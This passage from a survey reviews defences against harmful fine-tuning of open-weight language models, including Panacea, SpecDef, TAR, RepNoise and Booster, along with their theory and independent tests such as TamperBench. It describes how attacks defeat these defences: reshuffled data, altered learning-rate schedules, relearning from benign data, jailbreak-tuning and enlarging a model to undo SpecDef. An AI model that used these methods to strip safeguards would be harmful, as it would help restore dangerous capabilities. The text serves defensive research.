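The choice of layers mattered less than Wu and colleagues' theory suggests. They expect the middle layers to work best because task and safety information mix most there. At the default step size, the harmful score was 22.7 with layers 1 to 10, 22.6 with layers 11 to 20 and 24.0 with layers 21 to 30. Perturbing only layers 13 and 19 with a larger step gave 20.9, the lowest score of any layer setting. A run with random activation changes of the same size would help show how much the direction of v contributes.

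SAP takes about 2.5 times as long per step as ordinary fine-tuning but needs hardly any extra memory. With equal training time, five epochs of SAP still gave better results than fifteen epochs of the other methods. However, the provider has to spend the extra training time for every customer.

Wu and colleagues also attacked the finished models, in one case by reversing SAP's own rule so that v made harmful steps attractive. After ten epochs, the SAP model's harmful score had risen from under 24 to 27.6, while an ordinarily fine-tuned model reached about 60 by the fifth epoch. Direct fine-tuning on harmful examples was more effective. SAP slowed this attack during the first eight steps, but after 100 steps it reduced harmfulness by only about 5% on the instruction-following tasks. Wu and colleagues regard some increase in harmfulness as inevitable for open models. An attacker who holds the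 weights would pick the direct attack, so SAP mainly suits a fine-tuning service.

### A final step after fine-tuning

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) developed *Panacea* after experimenting with random noise. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B on maths problems mixed with 10% harmful examples, then added Gaussian noise to the weights. As the noise increased, the harmful score fell, but so did accuracy on the maths problems, which was 0.7% at the highest noise level, 0.1.

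Wang and colleagues conclude that noise can restore a model's safety. Their experiment supports a weaker claim, because the harmful score counts only harmful answers, so a model that produces nonsense also scores well. A useful method would have to lower the harmful score and keep the model able to do the user's task.

Panacea replaces the noise with a change that raises the harmful loss as much as possible:

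max over w of max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of λ[h(w + ε) − h(w)] − u(w)

At each step of the user's fine-tuning, Panacea computes ε with SAM's one-step approximation on a batch of harmful examples. It then updates the weights to lower the user's loss u and to increase the rise in h that ε would cause. When training ends, Panacea adds the most recent ε to the weights and keeps it there.

For small ρ, the bracket is about ρ‖∇h‖, where ∇h is the gradient of the harmful loss. Panacea makes this quantity large so that the provider's last step raises the harmful loss a lot, whereas Booster limits how far an attacker's next step can lower that loss by making nearly the same quantity small.

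The table shows harmful scores for Llama2-7B after fine-tuning on maths problems. Antidote, the strongest competitor, also repairs the model after fine-tuning.

| Harmful share of user data | Ordinary alignment | Vaccine | Booster | Antidote | Panacea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.2 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 5% | 27.5 | 15.6 | 21.0 | 14.0 | 9.9 |
| 10% | 45.8 | 25.4 | 42.3 | 27.2 | 20.1 |
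| 20% | 67.0 | 55.2 | 69.3 | 35.3 | 34.8 |

Average accuracy on the maths problems was 16.2% with Panacea and 15.8% with ordinary alignment. Accuracy this low has little room to fall, so it would show little damage. The results for Gemma2-9B are more convincing. Panacea lowered that model's harmful score from 37.8 to 10.7 while accuracy rose from 50.3% to 52.1%, so the harmful score did not fall merely because the model had stopped making sense. On news classification, the harmful score fell only from 54.3 to 44.5, and accuracy dropped by 2.4 points.

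Panacea also works on models that someone else has aligned. Averaged over the chat versions of Llama2, Gemma2 and Qwen2, the harmful score was 43.5 with ordinary fine-tuning, 30.5 with Antidote and 23.7 with Panacea. When the user's harmful examples came from a different source than the ones Panacea uses, Panacea lowered the score from 74.6 to 11.7 with 5% harmful data, but only from 84.8 to 41.7 with 10%.

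#### What the last step contributes

Nearly all of the effect comes from the final addition of ε. Without it, the Llama2 model trained with Panacea had a harmful score of 44.3, hardly better than the 45.8 for ordinary alignment. Reducing λ tenfold, from 0.001 to 0.0001, raised the final score only from 20.1 to 22.5. Ordinary fine-tuning followed by a single step up the harmful gradient might therefore do almost as well as the full procedure. Raising the harmful loss throughout training, with the objective λh(w) − u(w), worked much worse. Its best harmful score was 39.1, and stronger settings left the model unable to produce meaningful answers.

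The length of the last step controls the trade-off between safety and performance on the user's task. Wang and colleagues rescaled ε after training and measured both.

| Scale of ε | Harmful score | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32.9 | 17.8% |
| 1 (default) | 20.1 | 16.7% |
| 1.5 | 12.9 | 16.8% |
| 2 | 8.3 | 15.1% |
| 5 | 2.1 | 6.3% |

A step 1.5 times the default length gave a lower harmful score at the same accuracy, although the paper calls the default close to optimal. A provider could test several step lengths on each finished model, since rescaling ε needs no new training.

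The weights that ε changes most differ from model to model. In Llama2-7B they lie mainly in the earlier layers, in Gemma2-9B in the middle and last layers, and in Qwen2-7B towards the end. Protecting the same layers in every model may therefore miss important ones, which is a reason to select weights by their gradients or by probing the model itself.

Panacea lengthens a fine-tuning run from 0.17 to 0.42 hours. Wang and colleagues add up the time for alignment and one user's fine-tuning, and by that count Panacea takes less time than Vaccine or Booster. But Panacea adds 0.25 hours for every user, while Vaccine adds 0.54 hours and Booster 1.29 hours only once, during alignment. With runs of this size, Panacea's total added time exceeds Vaccine's from the third user and Booster's from the sixth.

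The method also assumes that the provider keeps the finished model on its own servers. A user who downloaded the model could train it further to lower the harmful loss that Panacea had raised in a single step.

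## What theory says about fine-tuning that leaves the protected neighbourhood

Training against weight perturbations aims to keep a model safe while its weights stay close to the developer's original values. For a very simple model, one can calculate exactly how far the weights can move before that protection fails. For a large network, the available proofs are too weak to be useful, and ordinary fine-tuning moves the weights much further than the perturbations used in training. Whether the model stays safe then depends mostly on the direction in which the weights move.

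### What a bound on weight changes can prove

Suppose a model refuses a prompt whenever the score w·x is positive, where w is the model's weights and x is the list of numbers that represents the prompt. For one prompt, the score is 0.6 and x has Euclidean length 2. A weight change ε alters the score by ε·x, which is at most ‖ε‖‖x‖, so no change shorter than 0.6/2 = 0.3 can bring the score to zero. A change of length 0.3 in the direction opposite to x brings it exactly to zero. Any fine-tuning run that ends less than 0.3 from the starting weights therefore preserves this refusal, whatever data and optimiser the attacker used.

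A classifier usually computes several scores, each with its own weights, and picks the highest. The margin m is the gap between the highest score and the runner-up. An attacker can lower the highest score and raise the runner-up at the same time, which takes a smaller total weight change than moving only one of them. With the same x and a margin of 0.6, a weight change of total length 0.6/(2√2), or about 0.21, is enough to close the gap.

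Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, extend this reasoning to networks with many layers. Let K be the most that the output scores can change for each unit of length that the weights move. Any ε that changes the predicted class must then satisfy

‖ε‖ ≥ m/(√2 K)

In the single-layer example, K is the length of x.

They also derive an exact formula for the smallest weight change in one layer that makes the network produce a chosen set of wrong scores on a single input. If z is the layer's input and δ is the change in the layer's output needed to produce those scores, the smallest weight change is δzᵀ/‖z‖², which has length ‖δ‖/‖z‖. The formula requires the later layers to be locally invertible, so that each nearby set of scores corresponds to one value of the layer's output.

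Evans and Tanner checked the formula on a five-layer network by training one layer at a time to misclassify a single point. The shortest successful change had length 0.110, compared with a calculated minimum of 0.104 for that layer. The formula gives the shortest change that produces one particular set of scores, but a shorter change might produce another set that also gives the wrong class. Only the bound with K covers every possible change.

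*Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) limits the change in each weight instead of the total length of the change. If no weight moves by more than r, the score w·x changes by at most r times the sum of the absolute values of x's entries. The inputs (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both have length 2, but their sums are 2 and 4. A score of 0.6 is therefore safe up to r = 0.3 for the first input and only up to r = 0.15 for the second.

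Tsai and colleagues follow the error from a change in an earlier layer forwards through the network. Each output of the changed layer can shift by at most r times the sum of the absolute values of the layer's inputs. Each later layer can multiply that shift by at most the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of its matrix. When all the layers change at once, their errors add up, and each error can be larger because earlier changes may have inflated that layer's inputs.

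### Why layer-by-layer bounds are loose

Multiplying the layers' worst-case amplification factors gives a valid bound on the damage, but it can vastly overstate it. The bound assumes that every layer amplifies the error as much as it can, but a layer may shrink the direction that the previous one amplifies most. For example, suppose a network has ten layers, where the odd ones double the first coordinate and halve the second, and the even ones do the reverse. Each layer can at most double an error, so the bound for all ten is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. But each even layer undoes the odd layer before it, so errors pass through the network unchanged.

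The problem grows with the size of the layers. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and weights of typical size 0.01, the absolute weights in a row sum to about 41. Over ten such layers, these sums multiply to a factor of more than 10¹⁶. A limit on r small enough to offset that factor would rule out any meaningful fine-tuning.

Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that errors grow rapidly as they pass through the layers, so training can allow for only small perturbations. Their bound still helped in training small networks. They added it to the loss of a four-layer classifier of handwritten digits, along with a penalty on large weights, and attacked the trained weights with 200 gradient steps. The area under the curve of accuracy against attack size was about twice that of an ordinary network.

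Evans and Tanner's bound was much tighter for a ten-layer network, where it followed the measured changes closely. That network had no nonlinear units, so they could multiply the later layers together and measure the amplification of the product, which accounts for any cancellation. A language model doesn't allow this exactly, so for Phi-2, a small one, they used a linear approximation to estimate how far one could compress the weights without changing the outputs on their test examples. They describe the result as a tool for analysing sensitivity, not a formal certificate.

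Refusals would also be harder to certify than image classifications. An image classifier makes one decision per input, but a refusal is a series of token choices, so an exact bound on the margin would cover only one token of one answer to one prompt. The set of possible harmful prompts also has no clear limit.

### What one-step training leaves unproven

To certify a radius, a developer needs an upper bound on the highest loss within it. SAM's single gradient step gives only a lower bound, because it finds one nearby point with higher loss and the maximum may be much higher. Tsai and colleagues derive upper bounds, which may overstate the worst case but never understate it.

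Tsai and colleagues point out that finding the exact worst case is hard even for a single example, because the loss may have many separate peaks within the radius. Training can reduce the loss at the point the search finds and leave a higher peak elsewhere. More ascent steps make this less likely but cannot rule it out. One-step training therefore gives no guarantee, even for a fine-tuning run that stays inside the radius, because a low worst-case loss after training shows only that the search found nothing worse.

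### How far fine-tuning moves the weights

Most runs would leave the radius anyway. Suppose that fine-tuning moves each of seven billion weights by 0.00001. The total shift has length

0.00001 × √7,000,000,000 ≈ 0.84

which is some 84 times the radius of 0.01 that Fan and colleagues used for sharpness-aware unlearning. This is the calculation behind the earlier estimate for a single AdamW step, and it is only illustrative, because real runs do not move all weights equally. A hundred such steps in the same direction would cover a distance of 84. A hundred steps in unrelated directions would cover about 8.4, since they partly cancel.

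The same radius can permit very different amounts of total change, depending on how a method measures it. Tsai and colleagues also trained with a radius of 0.01, but they applied it to each weight. In their digit classifier, which has about 111,000 weights, this permits a change with a total length of 3.3. In a model with seven billion weights, it would permit 837. Adversarial weight perturbation instead limits the change to 0.5% of each layer's length, which would permit a total of about 8.4 in the same model if the weights have a typical size of 0.02. Ten of the steps above would reach that limit if they all pointed the same way.

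The guarantee no longer applies once fine-tuning moves the weights outside the radius, but the model may still refuse. In the linear example, the shortest harmful change had length 0.3 because it pointed directly opposite to x. A change whose direction has a cosine similarity of −0.01 with x would need a length of 30 to remove the refusal, and a change at right angles to x would not remove it at any length.

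Evans and Tanner observed such a gap in ResNet-18, an image classifier. They had trained it to misclassify marked images once someone prunes it, which means setting a share of its weights to zero. For one image, the margin was 2.55 and K was about 564, so the bound protects the prediction against any shift shorter than 0.0032. Pruning 10% of the weights stayed within that distance and pruning 11% exceeded it. The prediction nevertheless survived until they had pruned 17%, a shift of 0.091 and about 29 times the protected distance, even though they had trained the network to fail when pruned. (The limit of 0.0032 is itself an estimate, because they measured K only at the original weights and the scores could change faster a short distance away.)

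If safety depends on only a few directions in weight space, a random shift would probably barely move the model along them. Springer and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the share of a random shift's squared length that falls within a small set of directions is close to that set's share of all dimensions. Suppose safety depends on only 100 directions in a model with seven billion weights. A random shift of length 0.84 would then have a component of length only about 0.0001 in those directions. That component is about a hundredth of the protected radius, although the full shift is 84 times the radius.

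### How curvature can turn harmless updates towards safety

Fine-tuning doesn't change the weights at random. Springer and colleagues propose that its path can start at right angles to the sensitive directions and still curve into them, and they give conditions under which this should happen.

They measure damage as the fall in the average log-probability of ideal safe answers, which is the rise in the alignment loss f. For a small weight change ε, this rise is about ½εᵀFε, where F is the Fisher information matrix. Under their assumptions, F equals the curvature of f at the starting weights. Let P be the projection onto the d directions in which F is largest, and let u be the user's loss, with gradient g and curvature matrix H at the starting weights. Their Alignment Instability Condition has three parts.

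1. Safety is sensitive in only a few directions. The d largest curvatures in F are all at least λ, and the others add up to almost nothing.
2. Fine-tuning starts out harmless. The part of the gradient that lies in the sensitive directions, Pg, is close to zero.
3. The user's loss bends the path towards them. The length of F^(1/2)PHg is at least some positive number c.

The third part comes from following the run a little further than its first step. Let t be the training time, roughly the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. The displacement is then

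ε(t) ≈ −t g + ½t² Hg

The first term is a straight line along the initial gradient, so under the second condition it has almost no component in the sensitive directions. The second term describes how the path curves, and it can point directly along those directions.

A model with two weights, both starting at zero, shows the effect. Let the alignment loss be f = 50w₂², so w₂ is the only sensitive direction, with curvature 100. Let the user's loss be u = −w₁ + 0.2w₁w₂. Its gradient at the start is (−1, 0), so the first step changes only w₁. Once w₁ is positive, the gradient along w₂ is 0.2w₁, so descent pushes w₂ down. After time t, w₁ is about t and w₂ is about −0.1t². The alignment loss is then about 0.5t⁴, which is 0.03 at t = 0.5, 0.5 at t = 1 and 8 at t = 2.

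In general, Springer and colleagues' bound has a leading term of c²t⁴/8, where t is the length of the run. The fourth power arises because movement into the sensitive directions grows with t² and the alignment loss grows with the square of that movement. The paper suggests that this fourth-power growth explains why refusals seem to disappear abruptly. Doubling the length of the run multiplies the loss by 16, so a model can look unharmed for most of a run and fail near the end.

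The formula also implies that flattening can delay the loss of safety but not prevent it. In the example, f is proportional to the curvature λ. If worst-case training cut λ by a factor of 16 and changed nothing else, fine-tuning would need only twice as long to cause the same damage. If the gradient pointed into the sensitive directions from the start, the damage would grow with t², and fine-tuning would need four times as long after the same flattening.

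### Assumptions behind the fourth power

The analysis treats training as a smooth flow down the gradient, whereas real runs take finite steps, use small batches and rescale the gradient with AdamW. It also assumes that the original model gives exactly the ideal distribution of safe answers. An appendix weakens this second assumption to require only that the alignment loss rises at least as fast as ½εᵀFε near the starting weights, up to a small error.

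The proof's lower bound on the damage is a t⁴ term minus an error that can grow as t³. In very short runs, t³ exceeds t⁴, so the bound can be negative and therefore uninformative. In long runs, the local approximation is no longer accurate. The damage could still grow as t⁴ over some intermediate range, but the proof does not establish that such a range exists for a real model.

The safe region may also curve. In the example, the alignment loss is lowest along the straight line w₂ = 0. Suppose instead that it is lowest along a curve, with f = 50(w₂ + 0.1w₁²)². At the starting weights the curvature is still 100 along w₂ and zero along w₁, so all three parts of the condition hold exactly as before. The fine-tuning run is also the same, but its path now bends along with the safe region, so the alignment loss at t = 1 is about 0.00005 instead of 0.5.

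The three-part condition is therefore not sufficient for fourth-power growth. Another appendix excludes this example by also requiring that the pull towards the sensitive directions outweigh the rate at which those directions turn as the weights move. Springer and colleagues do not measure whether real models meet this requirement, so their description of the damage as structurally inevitable goes further than the proof.

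### What the experiments tested

Springer and colleagues tested the first part of the condition by estimating F for each weight matrix in two small models, using gradients from 100 safe answers. In every matrix, a few large curvatures dominated, as the theory requires. But the test is weaker than it looks, because if each answer contributes one gradient, the estimate can have at most 100 non-zero curvatures out of 4,096, whatever the model.

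Their second test used an overlap score, εᵀFε, where ε is the weight change after fine-tuning. In an earlier comparison, this score separated most dangerous datasets from safe ones after full fine-tuning but not with LoRA. Because it uses only the final weights, it can show that harmful runs end up in sensitive directions, but not that curvature caused this. The provider also has to finish the fine-tuning before using the score to assess the risk.

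Some of the runs also caused no measurable harm. When the team fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B with LoRA on dialogue summaries or on 100 maths problems, its harmfulness score was 1.10 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.11 before. This is consistent with the theory if those runs had little coupling to the sensitive directions, but the team did not measure the coupling.

They consider the necessary curvature analysis to require too much computation. The full matrix H is infeasible to compute for a model with billions of weights, but the condition needs only the product Hg, which can be estimated from gradients at two nearby points. An even simpler and more direct test of whether the alignment loss rises with the fourth power of training time would be to record that loss throughout a run. Doubling the training time should then multiply the rise by about 16, or by about 4 if the gradient overlapped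 with the sensitive directions from the start.

### SpecDef and the speed of training

The alternative to controlling where fine-tuning goes is to make it too slow to reach its target weights. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) starts from the standard result that the number of gradient descent steps that guarantees a given outcome grows with the square of the product of the loss's highest curvature and the distance to the target weights.

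High curvature slows training because it limits the learning rate. Suppose the loss has curvature 10,000 in one direction and 1 in another. Gradient descent diverges unless the learning rate is below 2/10,000 = 0.0002. At that rate, each step covers 0.02% of the remaining distance in the flatter direction, so halving the distance takes about 3,500 steps.

SpecDef rewrites some of a model's weight matrices to increase the curvature of the loss by a very large amount while keeping the model's outputs practically the same. This is possible for the same reason that the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) can compute the same function but differ in sharpness. A multiplier α sets the strength of the change. With a high enough α, any learning rate that avoids divergence is so small that the updates are lost to numerical rounding.

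SpecDef is thus designed to produce high curvature, whereas SAM and related methods are designed to produce low curvature. SpecDef also slows all fine-tuning, including harmless fine-tuning, so legitimate users cannot adapt the model either. Rosati and colleagues call this a limitation and suggest that later versions might block training only on certain kinds of data.

They tested SpecDef on a version of Llama-3.1-8B from which another method had removed biosecurity knowledge. Without SpecDef, relearning raised accuracy on the WMDP biosecurity questions from 20% to above 60% within 26 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. With α = 10,000, every run diverged, after 10 to 13 steps on average, and accuracy stayed near chance. They count a run as divergent when the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, has doubled. SpecDef changed the model's scores on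 general tests by at most one point before any attack, even with α at a billion.

Moderate values of α can help the attacker. In a test with harmful examples and a learning rate of 0.000001, the undefended model needed 293 steps to exceed a harmfulness of 60%. With α = 1,000, runs took 33 steps on average and reached 67%, though at least one diverged. Rosati and colleagues explain that higher curvature also produces larger gradients, which speed up training as long as the steps remain stable. In this test, every run diverged only when α reached 1,000,000.

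### The cost of undoing the slowdown

Rosati and colleagues also prove that SpecDef cannot stop an attacker who knows how it works. Let M be the largest factor by which any weight matrix in the defended model can stretch its input. They show that an attacker can reduce M to its k-th root, without changing what the model computes, by making the model about k times as large. If M is 1,000,000, making the model about twice as large reduces M to 1,000, and making it about three times as large reduces M to 100.

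The defender gains little from a larger M, because squaring it, say from a million to a trillion, only doubles the size of the model the attacker needs. In an experiment on SmolLM2-360M, a small chat model, restoring fast training required a model about four times the size of the defended one at α = 100,000 and about ten times at α = 10,000,000. At the higher setting, the average time per training step rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. The extra computation could deter someone with a single graphics card, but not a well-funded group.

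A second theorem is meant to show that a more sophisticated version of SpecDef would have the same weakness. It assumes that a model's inputs are bounded and that components other than the weight matrices, such as activation functions, can amplify a signal only by a limited amount. Under those assumptions, only the weight matrices can raise the curvature without limit, and the attacker can always reduce the matrices' stretching factors by enlarging the model.

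A defender could in principle also slow training by trapping it in a poor local minimum or by increasing the distance to the target weights. Rosati and colleagues set aside the first method because such minima are rare and hard to find, and the second because fine-tuning usually starts close to its target and earlier attempts to lengthen the distance failed. These arguments are reasonable, but the two theorems do not prove them.

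### Which perturbation methods the theorem covers

The theorem applies to defences that slow training by raising curvature through the weight matrices. Rosati and colleagues claim at one point that it covers any open-weight method that maximises the time needed for harmful training, but their measurements do not support this broader claim. In models defended with TAR, RepNoise and NPO with SAM, among others, the stretching factors of the weight matrices were close to those of the undefended model, and none exceeded about 15. There would be nothing in these models for the theorem's attack to reduce. Rosati and colleagues accordingly concede in an appendix that the framework does not rule out these methods as a class.

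The theorem probably does not apply to other perturbation methods such as Vaccine and Booster either, although Rosati and colleagues did not measure them. None of these methods is designed to produce high curvature, but training could raise it as a side effect.

A method that the theorem does not cover may still be insecure. Rosati and colleagues argue that flattening the loss alone is unlikely to work, because an attacker can use a higher learning rate when the loss is flatter. If a defence makes the harmful gradient a quarter as long, an attacker who uses plain gradient descent can quadruple the learning rate and take steps of the original size. The defence works only if the loss curves so sharply in some other direction that the higher rate makes training diverge.

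They suspect that existing defences rely on this combination, where the harmful loss is flat in the directions that matter to the attacker and has ordinary curvature elsewhere. In several runs where a defence held, the gradient became very small and the loss stopped changing. But this resistance often failed when they moderately raised the curvature or used an optimiser that adapts to it. They next propose defences that deliberately control which directions are flat, but no theorem yet establishes how much effort an attacker would need to overcome one.

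## How the defences fare in independent tests

Most of the results so far come from the teams that designed the defences, who also chose the attacks. Outside testers have examined only some of the methods and have usually found less protection than the designers reported. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) re-tested TAR, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning runs, and an earlier defence called RepNoise. The team attacked the models that the developers of TAR and RepNoise had released, mostly with the kinds of attack that each defence was meant to resist.

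### RepNoise and its original results

RepNoise (representation noising), which Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, introduced, trains a model so that its hidden activations on harmful text look like random noise. Its objective is

min over w of L_harmless(w) + αN(w) − βh(w)

where L_harmless is the ordinary loss on harmless text, N measures how far the activations on harmful text are from Gaussian noise, and h is the harmful loss. If the activations carry no information about a harmful text, later training should have little to build on. RepNoise doesn't train against weight perturbations, but several developers of perturbation methods use it for comparison.

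Rosati and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7b-chat with harmful question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails. A classifier scored the answers from 0 to 1 for harmfulness, and the undefended model scored 0.05 before the attack.

| Defence | Lowest learning rate, 1,000 examples | Lowest learning rate, 10,000 examples | Highest learning rate, 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
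| Vaccine (ρ = 1) | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| RepNoise | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The comparison is also an independent test of Vaccine, which perturbs hidden activations during alignment. Vaccine helped against the mildest attack but hardly at all against the stronger ones. Huang and colleagues, who developed Vaccine, had tested it with harmful examples mixed into mostly benign data, whereas every training example in this comparison was harmful.

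The test may still be unfair to Vaccine. Vaccine's scores with radii of 1 and 10 were within 0.05 of each other in every attack, although the radius made a clear difference in Huang and colleagues' own experiments. Rosati and colleagues also started from an already aligned chat model, and Vaccine training may have changed it very little.

### Repeating an attack with the data in a different order

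The original attack code for RepNoise used no randomness. It presented the training examples in a fixed order, and the fine-tuned model always chose the most probable next token. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. The published scores were within the range they observed, but at the two higher learning rates, the most successful of the five runs left the RepNoise model almost as harmful as the undefended one.

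Qi and colleagues found the same problem with TAR. Tamirisa and colleagues, who developed it, had reported that two attacks failed completely and that a third restored accuracy on the biosecurity questions to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each of these attacks five times, the best run of each exceeded 60%. The model had scored about 70% before TAR removed the knowledge.

Averaging results over runs hides a defence's occasional failures. If an attack succeeds in one run out of five, a single test will miss it 80% of the time. An attacker who tries five times has a chance of about 67% (1 − 0.8⁵) of succeeding at least once.

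*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) gives further evidence that RepNoise's results vary between runs. With three different random seeds, its harmful score was 15.7, 44.4 and 36.9 in one attack, and 9.6, 46.2 and 42.2 in another. BECON, the paper's own method, varied by less than three points in either attack. RepNoise did better than BECON with the first seed and worse with the other two, so a comparison using only the first seed would have favoured RepNoise.

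### How the training code and settings change the result

Qi and colleagues next repeated the attacks with a widely used training program instead of the two teams' own code. Against RepNoise, the attacks became more consistent and left the model as vulnerable as the undefended one. Against TAR, they were generally more stable and more successful.

Part of the difference for RepNoise may come from an error in the original attack code. That code trained the model to predict every token, including the prompts and the padding that fills out short examples, whereas the standard program trained it only on the answers. Training on padding probably weakened the attack and so made the defence look stronger.

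Qi and colleagues also found that 75.3% of the items in RepNoise's test set appeared in the data used to train and attack the model. The effect of this overlap is hard to predict because both the defence and the attack trained the model on those items.

TAR was sensitive to the attacker's training settings too. One of its developers' own attacks succeeded only in some runs, but became reliable when Qi and colleagues changed just the learning-rate schedule. They trace the failures to the first few steps of training, when TAR's gradients are extremely large. The resulting updates seem to damage the model before it can relearn anything. With smaller early updates, the attacker's loss fell smoothly towards zero.

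Tamirisa and colleagues interpret the same stage of the attack differently. They show that the model's predictions stay close to maximum entropy for about the first 200 steps, which is what TAR trains for. Both accounts could be right, since TAR's training may have produced the high entropy by making the attack's early steps unstable. But a defence that works this way is fragile, because keeping training stable is a routine part of fine-tuning.

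LoRA attacks also largely broke TAR, as its developers had reported. In the first version of their paper, only two of the 28 biosecurity attacks used LoRA, so LoRA attacks made up about 7% of the published average. Twenty of the 28 trained on the same dataset with different settings. The average is therefore a better measure of TAR's resistance to training on that dataset than of its resistance to attacks in general.

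### Whether the knowledge was gone

The first released TAR model scored close to chance on the biosecurity questions in the standard test format. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama 3's usual chat format and read the answers from the full response, the model scored above 45%. They had not changed its weights, so the knowledge must still have been in the model.

The second release no longer had this weakness, but it was overly sensitive to harmless biology questions. When tested on a wider range of tasks than its developers had used, its general ability was noticeably lower. It also complied with some harmful requests that the original model would have refused.

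Another way to test whether knowledge was removed is to fine-tune the model on data that doesn't contain it. If the model's accuracy on the hazardous questions still rises, the knowledge must have been in the weights. Qi and colleagues trained the second TAR model on biology text covering knowledge that unlearning was supposed to leave intact, and it regained most of its accuracy on the biosecurity questions. In the developers' own test, which used economics texts and a much lower learning rate, that accuracy rose by only two points. Either the data or the learning rate could explain the difference.

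RepNoise failed a similar test. Fine-tuning on 100 examples without any harmful content, drawn from either the "identity-shifting" data in the 2023 study or Alpaca, restored much of the model's willingness to answer harmful questions. Rosati and colleagues had described RepNoise as removing information about harmful representations from the model, but Qi and colleagues conclude that it probably hides much of that information instead.

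### The reply from TAR's developers

Tamirisa and colleagues accepted two of the criticisms, one about the chat format and one about the shuffled data. They corrected the causes, which were contaminated training text and a data-order bug.

According to Qi and colleagues, the paper's first version claimed resistance to fine-tuning attacks of up to 5,000 steps, while the revised version claims resistance to "hundreds of steps". The revised version averages each attack's results over three random seeds.

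Qi and colleagues' attacks on TAR all ran for 1,000 steps, twice as long as the standard attack in the revised paper, so their results don't directly contradict the narrower claim. But an attacker could easily double the length of such a run. In their note on the revision, the developers don't discuss the changed learning-rate schedule or the recovery through harmless biology text.

Rosati and colleagues had already acknowledged that high learning rates can defeat RepNoise. In tests on refusals, Tamirisa and colleagues found that a RepNoise model complied with 74.5% of prompts after five attacks, slightly more than the 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training. The RepNoise model was a version of Llama 2 and the other a version of Llama 3, so the small difference means little.

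### TamperBench

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, built a common test for many models and defences. They first attacked 21 open models with up to 8 billion weights, including five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other teams had released. The nine kinds of tampering were

- two kinds of fine-tuning on benign data, with all weights trainable or with LoRA;
- the same two kinds on harmful data;
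- harmful fine-tuning in other languages;
- three kinds of "jailbreak-tuning", which combines harmful fine-tuning with techniques from adversarial prompting;
- direct changes to the model's internal representations while it runs.

For each model and each kind of tampering, Hossain and colleagues used an automatic search to try 40 attack configurations. They measured harm with StrongREJECT, which scores an answer from 0 to 1 for how far it complies and how specific and convincing it is. They measured general ability by accuracy on 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They report the most harmful result among attacks that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than 10% of its original value.

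Without a limit on how much capability the model may lose, a search for fine-tuning attacks can favour ones that ruin the model. When the search maximised the harm score alone, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 59% to 18%. A model this damaged may comply with every request but give an attacker little useful help.

Choosing the best of 40 attempts raises the scores, since some attempts do well by chance. But it raises them for both defended and undefended models, and an attacker can also pick the best attempt.

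For each of the 21 models, at least one attack raised the harm score above 0.74. Jailbreak-tuning was usually the most damaging, but ordinary harmful fine-tuning came close. The average harm score was 0.84 for the most effective kind of jailbreak-tuning, 0.82 for full harmful fine-tuning and 0.81 for harmful fine-tuning with LoRA. Direct changes to internal representations had a comparatively mild effect on models with 7 to 8 billion weights.

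#### Results for the defended models

The TAR model its developers released held up somewhat better than the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its worst score across all attacks was 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. But its MMLU-Pro accuracy before any attack was about 18%, compared with 45%. Hossain and colleagues attribute eight percentage points of that loss to answers in the wrong format and the rest to wrong answers.

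Latent adversarial training, a close relative of Vaccine, gave no clear protection. Stephen Casper, a member of the TamperBench team, helped develop that method, so this part of the test is not fully independent.

The team then trained seven defences itself on Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using the settings from the original papers. Three of them appear in earlier sections.

- With Booster, which limits how far a simulated step can lower the harmful loss, the average harm score over all malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended score on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.
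- With TAR, the average fell from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and did not improve on the other two models.
- With Targeted Vaccine, the average was still at least 0.70. On the two Llama models, MMLU-Pro accuracy fell from between 38% and 46% to between 7% and 9%, no better than guessing among ten options.

The collapse under Targeted Vaccine suggests that settings chosen for older models may not suit newer ones. The method's radius is a fixed length in activation space, so the same radius can be a small disturbance in one model and a large one in another. The 10% limit also means little for a model that has already lost nearly all its accuracy, because a tenth of 8% is about four or five of the 560 questions.

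#### A weaker attack and tuned defences

The full attacks were stronger than those some of the defences were designed to resist. Hossain and colleagues therefore also tested a short LoRA attack in which only 2% of the data was harmful. They tuned the settings of Booster and another implementation of TAR against this attack, then searched again for the best attack on the resulting models.

Tuned Booster lowered the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. Tuned TAR lowered the score from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Tuning also usually reduced the loss of general ability. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Booster lowered MMLU-Pro accuracy by 8 points after tuning, compared with 14 before.

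None of this helped against the full-strength LoRA attack, where every score was at least 0.82. The weak attack is a reasonable model of an attack through a fine-tuning service whose provider limits run length and removes most harmful examples. Booster may therefore be useful there if its settings suit the model, but the results give no reason to rely on it once the weights are public.

#### Methods that TamperBench leaves out

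TamperBench doesn't test RepNoise, sharpness-aware unlearning, Vulnerability-Aware Alignment (VAA), ShaPO, Antibody, SEAM, SpecDef or the original form of Vaccine. It also omits methods that act during or after the user's fine-tuning, such as Safety-Aware Probing and Panacea, because no one can enforce them on an open-weight model.

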